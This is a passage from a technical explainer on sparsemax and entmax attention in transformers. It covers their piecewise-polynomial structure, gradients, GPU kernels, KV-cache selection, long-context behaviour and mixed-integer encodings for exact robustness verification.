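First suppose the keys and values are fixed and only the query varies. Each score is then linear in the query, so the regions of score space correspond to regions of query space that also have flat faces. Let z̄, k̄ and v̄ be the plain averages of the scores, keys and values in the support. Since τ = z̄ − 1/|S|, each weight in the support is 1/|S| + z_j − z̄, and the weighted sum of the values is

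r = v̄ + Σ_{j in S} (z_j − z̄) v_j = v̄ + (1/√d_k) Σ_{j in S} v_j (k_j − k̄)ᵀ q

The head's output is the unweighted average of the attended values plus a fixed matrix times the query, so it is piecewise linear in the query.

If the query is fixed and the other tokens vary, the scores are still linear in those tokens, and the regions still have flat faces. But the head multiplies each weight by a value that now varies too, so the output is piecewise quadratic. If all the tokens vary, the scores are quadratic, and multiplying the weights by the values makes the output piecewise cubic.

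The smallest example has two tokens and vectors of one number each. The second token has a key and a value of 0, so its score is always 0. For x between −1 and 1:

| What varies | First token's score | Its weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query is x; the first key and value are 1 | x | (1 + x)/2 | (1 + x)/2 |
| The first key and value are x; the query is 1 | x | (1 + x)/2 | (x + x²)/2 |
| The query and the first key and value are all x | x² | (1 + x²)/2 | (x + x³)/2 |

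When x is above 1, the first token has all the weight and the outputs are 1, x and x. The curvature disappears there because a head that attends to a single token copies that token's value, which is linear in the token.

*Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (Lai, Lim and Liu, 2024) gives these degrees for a related design that replaces the softmax with a ReLU applied to each score, without making the weights sum to 1. It uses two rules for piecewise polynomials: multiplying two of them adds their degrees, and feeding one into another multiplies their degrees. The same rules apply to sparsemax, which has degree 1. The scores have degree 1 + 1 = 2, the weights 2 × 1 = 2, and the output 2 + 1 = 3. These are upper limits, and some pieces have a lower degree, as the example shows.

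The regions also change shape when all the tokens vary. The condition that a score is at most τ is then a quadratic inequality in the token vectors, so the boundaries between the pieces can be curved. If we knew the support of every query, we would know which piece we were on, but the formula on that piece would still be cubic. To make the head linear in the tokens, we would have to fix the attention weights, as Elhage and colleagues do when they freeze attention patterns.

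Encoder–decoder attention exactly fits the case where only the query varies, because the queries come from one text and the keys and values from another. In GPT-2's self-attention, the token that supplies the query also supplies a key and a value, so changing only that token changes its own score quadratically and the other scores linearly. If the token is outside its own support, the output is still linear in that token on that piece, though the piece may have a curved boundary. If the token is inside its own support, the output can be cubic, as in the last row of the table.

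### Normalisation, the MLP and the whole model

Each layer of a transformer also contains an MLP, the feed-forward network that follows the attention heads. GPT-2 normalises the vectors before the heads and again before the MLP. This layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation (with a small constant ϵ added to the variance), and then applies a learned gain and bias. Every step except the division is linear plus a constant.

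Because of the division, the model is not piecewise polynomial of any degree. For a vector (a, −a), the first entry after the division is a/√(a² + ϵ), which keeps rising towards 1 as a grows. A function with finitely many polynomial pieces can't do this, because its last piece would have to stay bounded as a grows, and only a constant polynomial does, which doesn't rise. The degrees above therefore hold for a head as a function of the normalised vectors it receives, but not of the vectors before normalisation.

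*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of layer normalisation that omits the division. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) fine-tunes a trained sparsemax model the size of GPT-2 small while replacing each measured standard deviation with a fixed number. All 25 normalisations then become linear maps plus constants, which can be merged into the layers that follow, and the model's loss rises by only 0.0087.

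The MLP applies an activation function between two linear maps. GPT-2's smooth activation, the GELU, isn't piecewise linear. Liao and colleagues use the ReLU, and Somani uses the LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Both functions are piecewise linear, so an MLP built with either one is too.

| Part of the model | Piecewise linear in its inputs? |
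|---|---|
| Maps to queries, keys and values, and the head's output map | yes, linear plus a constant |
| Scores (query times key) | only if the query or the keys are fixed |
| Sparsemax, with or without a mask | yes |
| Weighted sum (weight times value) | only if the weights or the values are fixed |
| Adding a layer's result to the token vectors | yes, linear |
| Layer normalisation | no, because of the division |
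| Layer normalisation with a fixed divisor | yes, linear plus a constant |
| MLP with ReLU or LeakyReLU | yes |
| MLP with GELU | no |
| Final map to a score for each possible next token | yes, linear |

With a ReLU or LeakyReLU and no division by a measured standard deviation, only the two products in each head are not piecewise linear, and they make the whole model piecewise polynomial. By the rules of Lai and colleagues, each layer can triple the degree, so a model with t layers has degree at most 3^t, or 531,441 for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. A solver can avoid expanding this polynomial by treating every score and weight as a separate variable, so that it handles products of only two variables at a time. A model of this size has about a million such products for a 10-token text, because each of its 144 heads has 55 query-key pairs, and each pair needs 64 products for the score and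 64 for the weighted sum.

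## Training and running transformers with sparsemax and entmax

Training computes how the loss, a measure of the model's error on a text, would change with each number in the network, then adjusts the learned matrices to lower it. Exact zeros change this process because a token with zero attention weight contributes nothing to the calculation.

### Tokens outside the support get no gradient

For one query of one head, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weighted sum r = Σ_j p_j v_j. The gradient with respect to the value v_j is p_j g, so a token with zero weight gets no gradient through its value.

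The same goes for its score. Write u_j = g·v_j for the rate at which the loss changes as token j gains weight. Multiplying by the sparsemax Jacobian from the previous section gives

- ∂loss/∂z_j = u_j − ū if token j is in the support
- ∂loss/∂z_j = 0 if it is not

where ū is the plain average of u over the support. The key k_j affects this query only through z_j, so its gradient is zero too. Under softmax, the gradient of a score is p_j (u_j − Σ_k p_k u_k), which is small for a token with little weight but almost never exactly zero.

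Take the four scores used so far, 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5, and let the tokens' values be the single numbers 2, 4, 10 and 6. The output is 2.7 under sparsemax and 4.35 under softmax. It changes at these rates as each score rises:

| Map | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax | −1.01 | −0.11 | +0.99 | +0.13 |

Suppose the correct output is 10, the third token's value. Under softmax, the first training step raises the third score. Under sparsemax, training can only shift weight between the first two tokens. If the values were fixed and each score could move on its own, gradient descent would lower the first score and raise the second by equal amounts until the second token had all the weight. Their leads over the third score would still add up to 1.5, so the third token would stay outside the support and the output would stay at 4.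 Every score's gradient would then be zero, because u_j equals ū when the support contains only one token.

In a real head, updates from other queries can bring a token into a query's support, because the scores are products of token vectors with W_Q and W_K, and every query in every text helps to adjust those matrices. Softmax also gives almost no gradient to a token that scores 10 below the top. The two maps differ most for tokens just below the threshold, such as the third token here, which has a softmax weight of 0.17.

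Having fewer nonzero gradients can also be an advantage. In a model with L layers and n tokens, the number of routes a gradient can take back through attention grows like n^L under softmax. If no support has more than s tokens, it grows like s^L. With four layers, 1,000 tokens and supports of at most 10, that is at most 10^4 routes instead of 10^12. Vasylenko and colleagues argue that gradients from distant tokens stay stronger with fewer routes.

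### One problem with two regularisers

Softmax and sparsemax look unrelated as formulas, but each solves a problem of the same form. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, write both as the p in the simplex with the largest value of

p·z + H(p)

The first term is the average score under the weights. On its own it would put all the weight on the top token, which is hard attention. The second term, the regulariser, is an entropy that rewards spreading the weight out. The two maps differ only in which entropy they use:

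- softmax uses the Shannon entropy, −Σ_j p_j log p_j
- sparsemax uses the Gini entropy, ½ Σ_j p_j (1 − p_j)

Sparsemax minimises the squared distance between p and z, which is Σ_j p_j² − 2 p·z + Σ_j z_j². The last sum doesn't depend on p, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising p·z − ½ Σ_j p_j². Since the weights sum to 1, adding ½ Σ_j p_j changes the objective only by the constant ½ and turns it into p·z plus the Gini entropy.

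For softmax, we attach a multiplier λ to the constraint that the weights sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to p_j to zero gives z_j − log p_j − 1 − λ = 0, so p_j is exp(z_j) times a constant shared by all tokens. The constraint determines that constant.

This form also explains why sparsemax produces zeros and softmax doesn't. As p_j approaches zero, the slope of softmax's Shannon term, −log p_j − 1, grows without limit, so giving a token a small enough weight always raises the total, however low its score. The slope of sparsemax's Gini term, ½ − p_j, never exceeds ½, so a token that scores far enough below the others gets zero weight.

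### Entmax: zeros without straight pieces

Peters and colleagues obtain a whole family of maps by using the Tsallis entropies, which have a parameter α:

H_α(p) = Σ_j (p_j − p_j^α) / (α(α − 1))

At α = 2 this is the Gini entropy, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the Shannon entropy. Setting the derivative to zero as before gives z_j − p_j^(α−1)/(α − 1) = constant for every token with weight. Solving for p_j gives the α-entmax formula:

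p_j = max((α − 1) z_j − τ, 0)^(1/(α−1))

Again a single threshold τ makes the weights sum to 1, though a token now gets zero when (α − 1) z_j, rather than z_j itself, is at or below it. At α = 2 the exponent is 1 and the formula is that of sparsemax. At α = 1.5 it is max(z_j/2 − τ, 0)². For the four example scores:

| Map | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (α = 1) | 0.429 | 0.318 | 0.174 | 0.078 |
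| 1.5-entmax | 0.557 | 0.355 | 0.088 | 0 |
| Sparsemax (α = 2) | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0 | 0 |

Any α above 1 can produce exact zeros. A token that scores 1/(α − 1) or more below the top score always gets zero weight. That gap is 1 for sparsemax, 2 for α = 1.5 and 10 for α = 1.1, so zeros become rarer as α approaches 1. Correia and colleagues learn α separately for each head during training.

The straight pieces disappear as soon as α drops below 2. Take two tokens with scores t and 0. At α = 1.5 and for t between −2 and 2, the first token's weight is

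½ + t√(8 − t²)/8

This reaches 1 at t = 2 with a slope of zero, so the curve joins the flat stretch smoothly, whereas the sparsemax ramp has a corner there. Because of the square root, 1.5-entmax isn't even piecewise polynomial. The boundaries between supports are also curved, because a token gets weight if the squares of half the leads over it add up to less than 1, while sparsemax adds up the leads themselves. A solver that handles only linear constraints can therefore represent sparsemax exactly but not 1.5-entmax, which would need quadratic equations in addition to the products that every head already contains.

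In exchange, the gradients depend on the weights again. Peters and colleagues show that the Jacobian of α-entmax is Diag(s) − ssᵀ/Σ_j s_j, where s_j is p_j^(2−α) for tokens in the support and zero for the rest. This gives the softmax Jacobian at α = 1, where s_j is p_j, and the sparsemax Jacobian at α = 2, where s_j is 1 for tokens in the support. At α = 1.5, s_j is the square root of the weight. The third token in the example, which sparsemax excludes, then affects the output at a rate of 1.73 per unit of score, compared with 0.99 under softmax, while the fourth token still gets no gradient. Peters and colleagues suggest that such gradients may be more informative than those of sparsemax.

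Attention with these maps can also be read as kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new point by averaging stored values, with weights that fall as the stored points get farther away. The function that sets those weights is the kernel. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) treats the query as the new point and the keys as the stored points. If all queries and keys have length 1, then k·q = 1 − ½‖k − q‖², so a high score means a short distance. Softmax attention then corresponds to a Gaussian kernel, which is positive at every distance. Sparsemax corresponds to the Epanechnikov kernel, max(1 − ‖k − q‖²/h², 0), which is zero beyond a radius h. With scores k·q/γ, the radius is h = √(2 − 2γτ), so a higher threshold τ means a smaller neighbourhood. Each query's radius is the one at which its weights sum to 1 without normalisation. The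 kernel for 1.5-entmax is the square of the Epanechnikov kernel, known as the biweight kernel. In an ordinary transformer, keys differ in length and a long key can score highly from far away, so the picture of a sphere around the query is only approximate.

### What sparsemax costs in model quality

Somani provides the most direct measurement of sparsemax in a language model. He trained a model the size of GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, once with softmax and once with sparsemax. Sparsemax alone raised the validation loss from 3.1340 to 3.1973. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so the sparsemax model gave correct tokens a geometric mean probability about 6 per cent lower. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 52.98 to 55.72.

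Somani reports one figure per configuration, with no spread across repeated runs, so part of the gap could be due to chance. A second sparsemax model, which also had LeakyReLU activations, reached almost the same loss on OpenWebText, 3.1969. The gap is therefore more likely to come from a lucky softmax run or from sparsemax itself than from one unlucky sparsemax run.

The effect of sparsemax on accuracy varies in other experiments. Peters and colleagues trained recurrent translation models, which predate transformers, with softmax (α = 1), 1.5-entmax (α = 1.5) and sparsemax (α = 2). 1.5-entmax gave the best translations in all six language directions. From English to Japanese, the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, was 25.21 for softmax, 26.00 for 1.5-entmax and 23.84 for sparsemax. But these models used the same α in the attention and in the output layer, and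 the output layer seems to account for most of the difference. When Peters and colleagues varied only the attention's α from German to English, accuracy hardly changed. In the models that used the same α in both places, the average number of source tokens with nonzero attention weight fell from 24.25 with softmax to 5.55 with 1.5-entmax and 3.75 with sparsemax.

Santos and colleagues tested sparsemax in Memory Mosaics, a relative of the transformer in which each token's query is also its key. On simple children's stories, the 12-layer sparsemax and softmax models reached roughly the same validation loss. On a task that requires inferring the rules of an artificial language from examples, both reached 95.4 per cent accuracy with 40,000 training examples. All these models had fewer than a billion parameters.

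Gonçalves and colleagues trained the largest models in this group, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens, but their entmax models used α = 1.5 rather than sparsemax's α = 2. They compared softmax and entmax on nine short-text benchmarks, using two ways of encoding token position. RoPE, the usual method, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. NAPE gives half the heads no position information and lowers attention scores in the other half in proportion to the distance between tokens.

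| Model | Softmax average | 1.5-entmax average |
|---|---|---|
| 350M, RoPE | 47.3 | 47.7 |
| 350M, NAPE | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| 1B, RoPE | 52.5 | 51.2 |
| 1B, NAPE | 53.0 | 53.1 |

So replacing softmax with 1.5-entmax makes the model little or no worse on short texts at this scale. But formal verification benefits from linear pieces, which only α = 2 (sparsemax) provides. For a GPT-2-sized transformer with sparsemax, the best available estimate is still Somani's loss increase of 0.0633.

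### Why the threshold was slow on graphics processors

Sparsity slowed training only slightly in the translation models of 2019. On one graphics processor (GPU), Peters and colleagues processed about 14,500 words per second in training with softmax and 13,000 with 1.5-entmax, which they computed by sorting only the highest scores. But sentences are short, and FlashAttention has since made softmax attention much faster. This GPU program avoids storing the full n by n table of scores by loading queries and keys in blocks into the chip's small, fast memory, computing the scores there and discarding them after use.

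FlashAttention builds up the softmax's sum of exp(z_j) block by block, subtracting the highest score seen so far to avoid overflow. When a later block contains a higher score, it can correct the old sum by multiplying it by one number, because subtracting a constant from every score scales every exponential by the same factor. The corresponding sum for sparsemax, Σ_j max(z_j − τ, 0), can't be corrected this way. Raising the threshold τ removes some terms and reduces the rest by a fixed amount rather than a fixed factor.

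The alternatives for finding the threshold τ were all awkward on a GPU. Sorting needs the whole list of scores at once. Bisection repeatedly halves an interval that contains τ. Narrowing an interval of length 1 to about 0.001 takes ten passes, and each pass recomputes all the scores from the keys. The first version of AdaSplash, GPU code for entmax from 2025, used a faster search but still needed several passes.

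AdaSplash-2 (Gonçalves et al., April 2026) reduces this with the binned search described earlier. For each block of queries, it goes through the keys as follows.

1. It finds the highest score for each query.
2. It shifts the scores so that the highest is 1 and counts how many fall into each of eight bins between 0 and 1. Scores below 0 can't get weight, so it leaves them out.
3. It computes a first threshold from the bin counts and refines it on the actual scores. At the same time it records which blocks of weights contain anything other than zeros.
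4. It computes the weighted sum of the values, skipping the blocks that contain only zeros.

For sparsemax, the four example scores after the shift are 1.0, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.7, and the true threshold is 0.35. The bins are 0.125 wide, and the method treats each score as if it were at the lower edge of its bin, which gives 0.875, 0.625 and 0 for the first three. The threshold for these three numbers is (0.875 + 0.625 − 1)/2 = 0.25. With that threshold, the weights for the actual scores would sum to 0.75 + 0.45 = 1.2, which is 0.2 too much. Two tokens are above the threshold, so raising it by 0.2/2 removes the excess and gives exactly 0.35. One step is enough here because the total weight is linear in the threshold τ as long as the same tokens stay above τ.

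The eight counts for one set of keys fit into a single 64-bit integer, so they stay in fast memory. The backward pass computes the gradients and takes longer than the forward pass. During this pass, AdaSplash-2 reuses the record of non-zero blocks from step 3, since tokens outside the support have zero gradients.

Gonçalves and colleagues measured the speed on a single NVIDIA A6000. With random inputs, AdaSplash-2 was at least as fast as FlashAttention-2 when more than about 60 per cent of the blocks were all zeros, and more than twice as fast at the highest sparsity. A block covers 64 queries and 64 keys, and the program can skip it only if all 4,096 weights are zero, so zeros scattered among positive weights save no time. At the block sparsity learned by their 1-billion-parameter model with α = 1.5, AdaSplash-2's forward pass was slower than FlashAttention-2's, but its backward pass was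 faster. Its overall speed relative to FlashAttention-2 improved with longer texts.

The code also computes sparsemax. For the same scores, sparsemax never gives weight to a token that 1.5-entmax excludes, so it could skip at least as many blocks. But a model trained with sparsemax would have different scores. The comparison also leaves out FlashAttention-3, a version of the softmax code tuned for NVIDIA's newer Hopper processors.

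### Generating text without reading every key

A language model generates text one token at a time. It caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens and compares each new token's query with every key. For long texts, reading the cache from memory takes most of the time. Zero attention weights don't reduce this time by themselves, because an entmax head has to read all the keys to determine which weights are zero.

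*EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) avoids most of this reading. It splits the cache into pages and stores the smallest and largest value of each key coordinate in each page. From these, it computes an upper bound on all of a page's scores without loading the keys. For each coordinate, it multiplies the query entry by the smallest and largest key values and keeps the larger product. The bound is the sum of these products divided by √d_k. It then loads only promising pages and applies entmax to the tokens in them.

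If the loaded pages contain the whole support, the output exactly matches that of the full cache, because tokens at or below the threshold don't affect the weights of the others. Softmax has no such guarantee, because it gives some weight to every token, including those in pages that aren't loaded.

The page bounds can also guarantee that no part of the support is missing. Duarte and colleagues prove that a page can be skipped safely if its bound, multiplied by α − 1, is no higher than some number that is at most τ. The threshold of the loaded tokens alone is such a number, because adding tokens never lowers the threshold. A program could therefore compute this threshold from the pages it has loaded and compare it with the scaled bounds of all the others. If none exceeds it, the output is exact.

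The fastest version of EntmaxKV lacks this guarantee. It models the scores in each page as a normal distribution, estimates τ from the pages' means and variances, and loads the pages that probably contain a token with a score above τ. With a cache of a million tokens, one attention step took 3.6 milliseconds. That was 2.88 times as fast as full softmax attention and 5.5 times as fast as full entmax attention, so entmax without page selection took nearly twice as long as softmax.

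To test accuracy, Duarte and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter NAPE models of Gonçalves and colleagues, with α = 1.5 for entmax. On RULER, a set of retrieval and counting tasks in long texts, the average scores at 32,000 tokens were:

| Method | Softmax | 1.5-entmax |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 34.7 | 38.5 |
| Highest-bounded pages, 1,024 tokens | 8.8 | 36.2 |
| Pages chosen by the normal model | not applicable | 41.2 |

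When the model reads only about 3 per cent of the cache, softmax loses three quarters of its score, while entmax's score changes little. Entmax scores 41.2, higher than its 38.5 with the full cache, so the selection can't have been exact throughout. Exact selection would have given the same score apart from rounding.

### Texts longer than those in training

If attention scores stay within a fixed range, the largest possible softmax weight shrinks as the text gets longer. With n tokens, temperature T and scores within a range of width R, no token can get a weight above exp(R/T)/n. At R = 10 and T = 1, the top token in a text of a million tokens gets at most 2.2 per cent.

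Vasylenko and colleagues state this in terms of the Shannon entropy of the weights, which is log n when all n weights are equal. The bound on the top weight implies that the entropy is at least log n − R/T. The ratio of the entropy to log n therefore approaches 1 as n grows, so softmax attention with bounded scores becomes almost as spread out as it can be. They call this complete dispersion, and it happens at any fixed temperature.

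With entmax, the entropy is at most the logarithm of the support's size. If that size grows no faster than n^β for some β below 1, the entropy divided by log n is at most β in the limit. The theorem shows that entmax can stay concentrated but doesn't guarantee it, since the support may still include every token if one token's score is only 0.5 above the rest.

How fast the support grows with the number of tokens n depends on α. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A token whose score is x below the top has about nx tokens above it, which lead it by x/2 on average. Sparsemax gives it nonzero weight if these leads sum to less than 1, which means nx²/2 < 1, so the support contains about √(2n) tokens. The same calculation for α = 1.5 gives about 2.3 n^(2/3).

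| Tokens in the text | In the sparsemax support | In the 1.5-entmax support |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 229 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 22,894 |

Both supports grow in absolute terms but shrink as a share of the text.

A related problem is that softmax models can lose the ability to distinguish long texts. Vasylenko and colleagues measured how much the final token's vector changed when they added one token to a text. For a family of inputs they constructed, the change quickly fell towards zero under softmax as the text grew. Under entmax with α = 1.5, 1.75 and 2, it stayed clearly above zero up to 128,000 tokens, and it was larger for higher α. They chose the inputs to show that entmax can preserve the difference, so we can't infer from this result how often it does so in ordinary text.

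Entmax has the opposite weakness, mentioned earlier: at a fixed temperature, a head may give weight to too few tokens in a long text, because the scores spread out. For n independent, normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the gap between the highest and the lowest grows like 2σ√(2 log n). By this formula, it is 5.8σ for 64 tokens and 9.4σ for 65,536. To prevent this over-pruning, Vasylenko and colleagues multiply the scores by a factor that depends on the length of the text:

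ASEntmax(z) = α-entmax((δ + β (log n)^γ) z)

The factor is one divided by the temperature. Each head computes a positive β and a γ of either sign from the query token. As the text grows, attention gets sharper if γ is positive and softer if it is negative. With δ = 0 and γ = −0.5, the factor exactly cancels the growth in the formula above. With β = 0 and δ = 1, the map is ordinary entmax.

They tested this on associative recall, where the model reads pairs of keys and values and then has to return the values for several keys. The models had four layers, used NAPE and trained only on texts of 64 tokens, with α = 1.5 for both entmax versions. SSMax is softmax with a length-dependent factor on the scores. The table gives the percentage of answers that were entirely correct:

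| Map | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8 | 80.2 | 3.0 |
| SSMax | 98.3 | 90.6 | 26.7 |
| 1.5-entmax | 92.7 | 66.8 | 9.3 |
| ASEntmax (α = 1.5) | 99.6 | 99.0 | 95.3 |

ASEntmax is still 95.3 per cent accurate at about 1,000 times the training length. Neither exact zeros nor a length-dependent factor explains this alone, because plain 1.5-entmax did worse than softmax at the first two lengths, and SSMax, which has a length-dependent factor, falls to 26.7 per cent. Results on this task can also vary a lot between training runs. Santos and colleagues trained Memory Mosaics with 1.5-entmax on it three times, and accuracy at 4,096 tokens averaged 23 per cent, with 42 per cent in the best run.

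The advantage also depends on the task. When models had to reverse a sequence, softmax failed completely at twice the training length, while ASEntmax was right 96.4 per cent of the time at four times that length and 56.7 per cent at eight. In copying, SSMax was more accurate than ASEntmax at 64 times the training length, at 95.8 per cent against 86.6. No method could sort sequences of eight times the training length.

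Whether entmax beats softmax also depends on how the model encodes position. In the 1-billion-parameter models of Gonçalves and colleagues, 1.5-entmax beat softmax on RULER at 32,000 tokens with NAPE (39.4 to 36.8) but lost with RoPE (23.4 to 27.3). NAPE penalizes distance in some heads and gives the others no position information. The penalty works well with entmax's threshold because it lowers the scores of distant tokens until their weights are exactly zero, so those heads attend only within a window with a sharp edge. The other heads can still attend to any token. RoPE makes scores rise and fall with distance, so entmax can give zero weight to stretches of text between the tokens it keeps.

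Vasylenko and colleagues also trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, but do not give α for them in the main text. On scientific papers of 16,000 tokens, plain entmax lowered perplexity from 12.71 to 10.07, and the adaptive factor lowered it further to 10.01. But when the models had to find a single fact in a text of that length, softmax succeeded in 0.8 per cent of cases, plain entmax in 1.2, SSMax in 75.2 and ASEntmax in 97.4.

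## Exact robustness verification by mixed-integer programming

Liao and colleagues used the piecewise linearity of sparsemax to compute exactly how far an input has to move before a small transformer misclassifies it.

Robustness verification asks whether small changes to an input can change a model's answer. Suppose a classifier correctly assigns input x to class c, and let f_i(x′) be its output for class i on a changed input x′. The margin is

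m(x′) = f_c(x′) − max_{i≠c} f_i(x′)

and the answer stays the same as long as the margin is positive. The classifier is robust at x with radius ε if the margin is positive for every x′ within distance ε of x. The distance may be the largest change in any one number of the input, or the sum of all the changes. Liao and colleagues use the sum in their comparisons and look for the closest input that the model gets wrong:

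minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and m(x′) ≤ 0

If no x′ meets both constraints, the model is robust at x with radius ε.

An attack can show that a model isn't robust by finding a misclassified input, but a failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because the attack may have been too weak. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that new attacks later defeated several defences that had looked successful when published.

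### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier analyzes the exact set of outputs that the allowed inputs can produce. Given enough time, it finds either a misclassified input or a proof that none exists. An incomplete verifier analyzes a larger, simpler set that contains those outputs. Its proofs are also valid, but it can't always determine whether a model is robust. If the smallest true margin is 0.2 and the simpler set includes margins down to −0.3, the model is robust but the verifier can't prove it. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call such cases false alarms in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*.

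In practice, complete verifiers run with a time limit, so they also leave some cases undecided. According to Tjeng and colleagues, they still differ from incomplete verifiers in that they settle more cases given more time.

### A ReLU with one binary variable

A mixed-integer linear program optimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. To verify a network of linear maps and ReLUs this way, we have to write y = max(x, 0) as linear constraints. Suppose we know that x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng and colleagues add a binary variable a, which is either 0 or 1, and require

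- y ≥ x
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the first and last constraints give y = x, and the second requires x ≥ 0. If a = 0, the second and third give y = 0, and the first requires x ≤ 0. So the constraints allow exactly the points on the graph of the ReLU. This is a big-M encoding, in which a constant (here u or −l) is large enough that a constraint has no effect at one value of the binary variable a.

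If the bounds show that the ReLU's input x can't change sign, the ReLU is linear over all allowed inputs and needs no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues call such units stable.

Solvers handle the binaries by branch and bound. The solver first lets every binary take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that it can solve quickly. The solution gives a bound on the true optimum. If that bound isn't enough to decide whether the network is robust, the solver picks a binary, creates one problem with it set to 0 and another with it set to 1, and repeats the process on both. N unstable ReLUs could require 2^N problems, but a good bound often rules out a whole branch. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) shows that earlier verification methods are special cases of this procedure.

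The amount of branching depends on how loose the relaxed constraints are. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example of the ReLU of x_1 + x_2 − 1.5, where both variables lie between 0 and 1. At x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0 the true output is 0, but with a = ½ the big-M constraints allow any output up to 0.25. The tightest convex relaxation would allow only 0 there. Even so, *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes big-M as the most widely used encoding for ReLUs. A tighter alternative brought no significant speed-up in tests by the researchers who proposed it.

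Tighter bounds on the inputs to each ReLU make verification faster. Tjeng and colleagues verified an image classifier in an average of 3.5 seconds per image when they computed those bounds only over the allowed changes to the image, compared with 58 seconds when they computed them over all valid images. They could also verify networks with over 100,000 ReLUs because a large fraction of the units were stable.

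### Sparsemax by sorting

Liao and colleagues encode the sorting algorithm for sparsemax line by line. For one query with n scores:

1. They sort the scores with an n by n table of binaries P that has a single 1 in each row and each column. The sorted scores are z_(i) = Σ_j P_ij z_j, and the constraints z_(1) ≥ z_(2) ≥ … ≥ z_(n) force P to put them in order.
2. They find the size of the support with n more binaries s_1, …, s_n. Here s_k is 1 if r_k = 1 + k z_(k) − (z_(1) + … + z_(k)) is positive, and 0 otherwise. The size of the support is s_1 + … + s_n.
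3. They compute the threshold τ from the sum of the scores in the support. The formula divides by the size of the support, which is itself a variable, so they use a quadratic constraint: size × τ = sum − 1.
4. The weights are max(z_j − τ, 0), which has the same form as a ReLU.

The quantity r_k is 1 minus the total amount by which the higher scores exceed the k-th score. For the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5, r_1 to r_4 are 1, 0.7, −0.5 and −2.9, so the first two binaries are 1 and the support has two tokens.

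Two big-M constraints tie each s_k to the sign of r_k:

- r_k ≤ M⁺ s_k
- −r_k + η ≤ M⁻_k (1 − s_k)

where η is a small positive number such as 10⁻⁶. If s_k = 0, the first constraint makes r_k at most 0. If s_k = 1, the second makes it at least η. Strictly, the encoding leaves out inputs for which some r_k lies between 0 and η, so it is exact only up to that tolerance.

The constants should be as small as possible. If r_2 = 0.7, then s_2 must be at least 0.7 in the relaxed problem when M⁺ = 1, but only at least 0.007 when M⁺ = 100, which barely restricts it. Liao and colleagues prove two lemmas about the smallest valid constants. The first shows that M⁺ can be 1 for every k, because r_1 is always 1 and r_k never increases with k. The second uses w, the highest upper bound on any score minus the lowest lower bound. Each of the k − 1 higher scores exceeds the k-th by at most w, so r_k is at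 least λ_k = 1 − (k − 1)w. If λ_k is positive, the second constraint is unnecessary. Otherwise M⁻_k can be |λ_k| + η.

Suppose each of the four scores can move by 0.1 in either direction. They then lie between −0.6 and 1.3, so w is 1.9, and the values of λ_k are 1, −0.9, −2.8 and −4.7. The first token needs no second constraint, and the constants for the other three are 0.9 + η, 2.8 + η and 4.7 + η.

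### A shorter encoding from the optimality conditions

Sorting isn't necessary. The following encoding is a derivation from the optimality conditions for the projection, not something that Liao and colleagues tested. Those conditions were

p_j = z_j − τ + μ_j, μ_j p_j = 0, p_j ≥ 0, μ_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j p_j = 1

All of them are linear except μ_j p_j = 0, which says that at least one of the two numbers is zero. One binary b_j per token can express that:

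- p_j ≤ b_j
- μ_j ≤ M_j (1 − b_j)

If b_j = 0, the weight is zero. If b_j = 1, then μ_j is zero and the weight is z_j − τ. The first constraint needs no constant because a weight is never above 1. The second needs an upper bound M_j on μ_j, which equals τ − z_j when the token has no weight. Since τ is always below the top score, M_j can be the largest of the scores' upper bounds minus the lower bound on z_j. If each of the four scores can move by 0.1, M_j is 1.1 for the third token and 1.9 for the fourth.

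For given scores, these constraints imply the optimality conditions, which only the sparsemax weights satisfy. A token exactly at the threshold can have b_j = 0 or b_j = 1, but its weight is zero either way. The encoding needs no tolerance η, and all its constraints are linear.

For n tokens, it uses n binaries per query, while the table P alone uses n². That may or may not make it faster to solve, because solve time also depends on how tight the relaxation is. If we fix the four scores at their original values and let the binaries take fractional values, the first weight can be anywhere from about 0.375 to its true value of 0.65. A solver would have to branch, or use bounds on the weights, to rule out the values below 0.65.

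### Where the quadratic constraints come from

The quadratic constraint for τ comes from sorting, and the shorter encoding avoids it. The products in step 1 each multiply a binary by a score, so a few linear constraints can replace them exactly if we have bounds on the score. But no encoding of sparsemax removes the head's products of queries with keys and of weights with values. When both factors depend on the input, the solver has to keep the product as a quadratic constraint, which makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. This is much harder to solve than a mixed-integer linear program. Ataei also traces the difficulty of certifying attention heads to the product of query and key.

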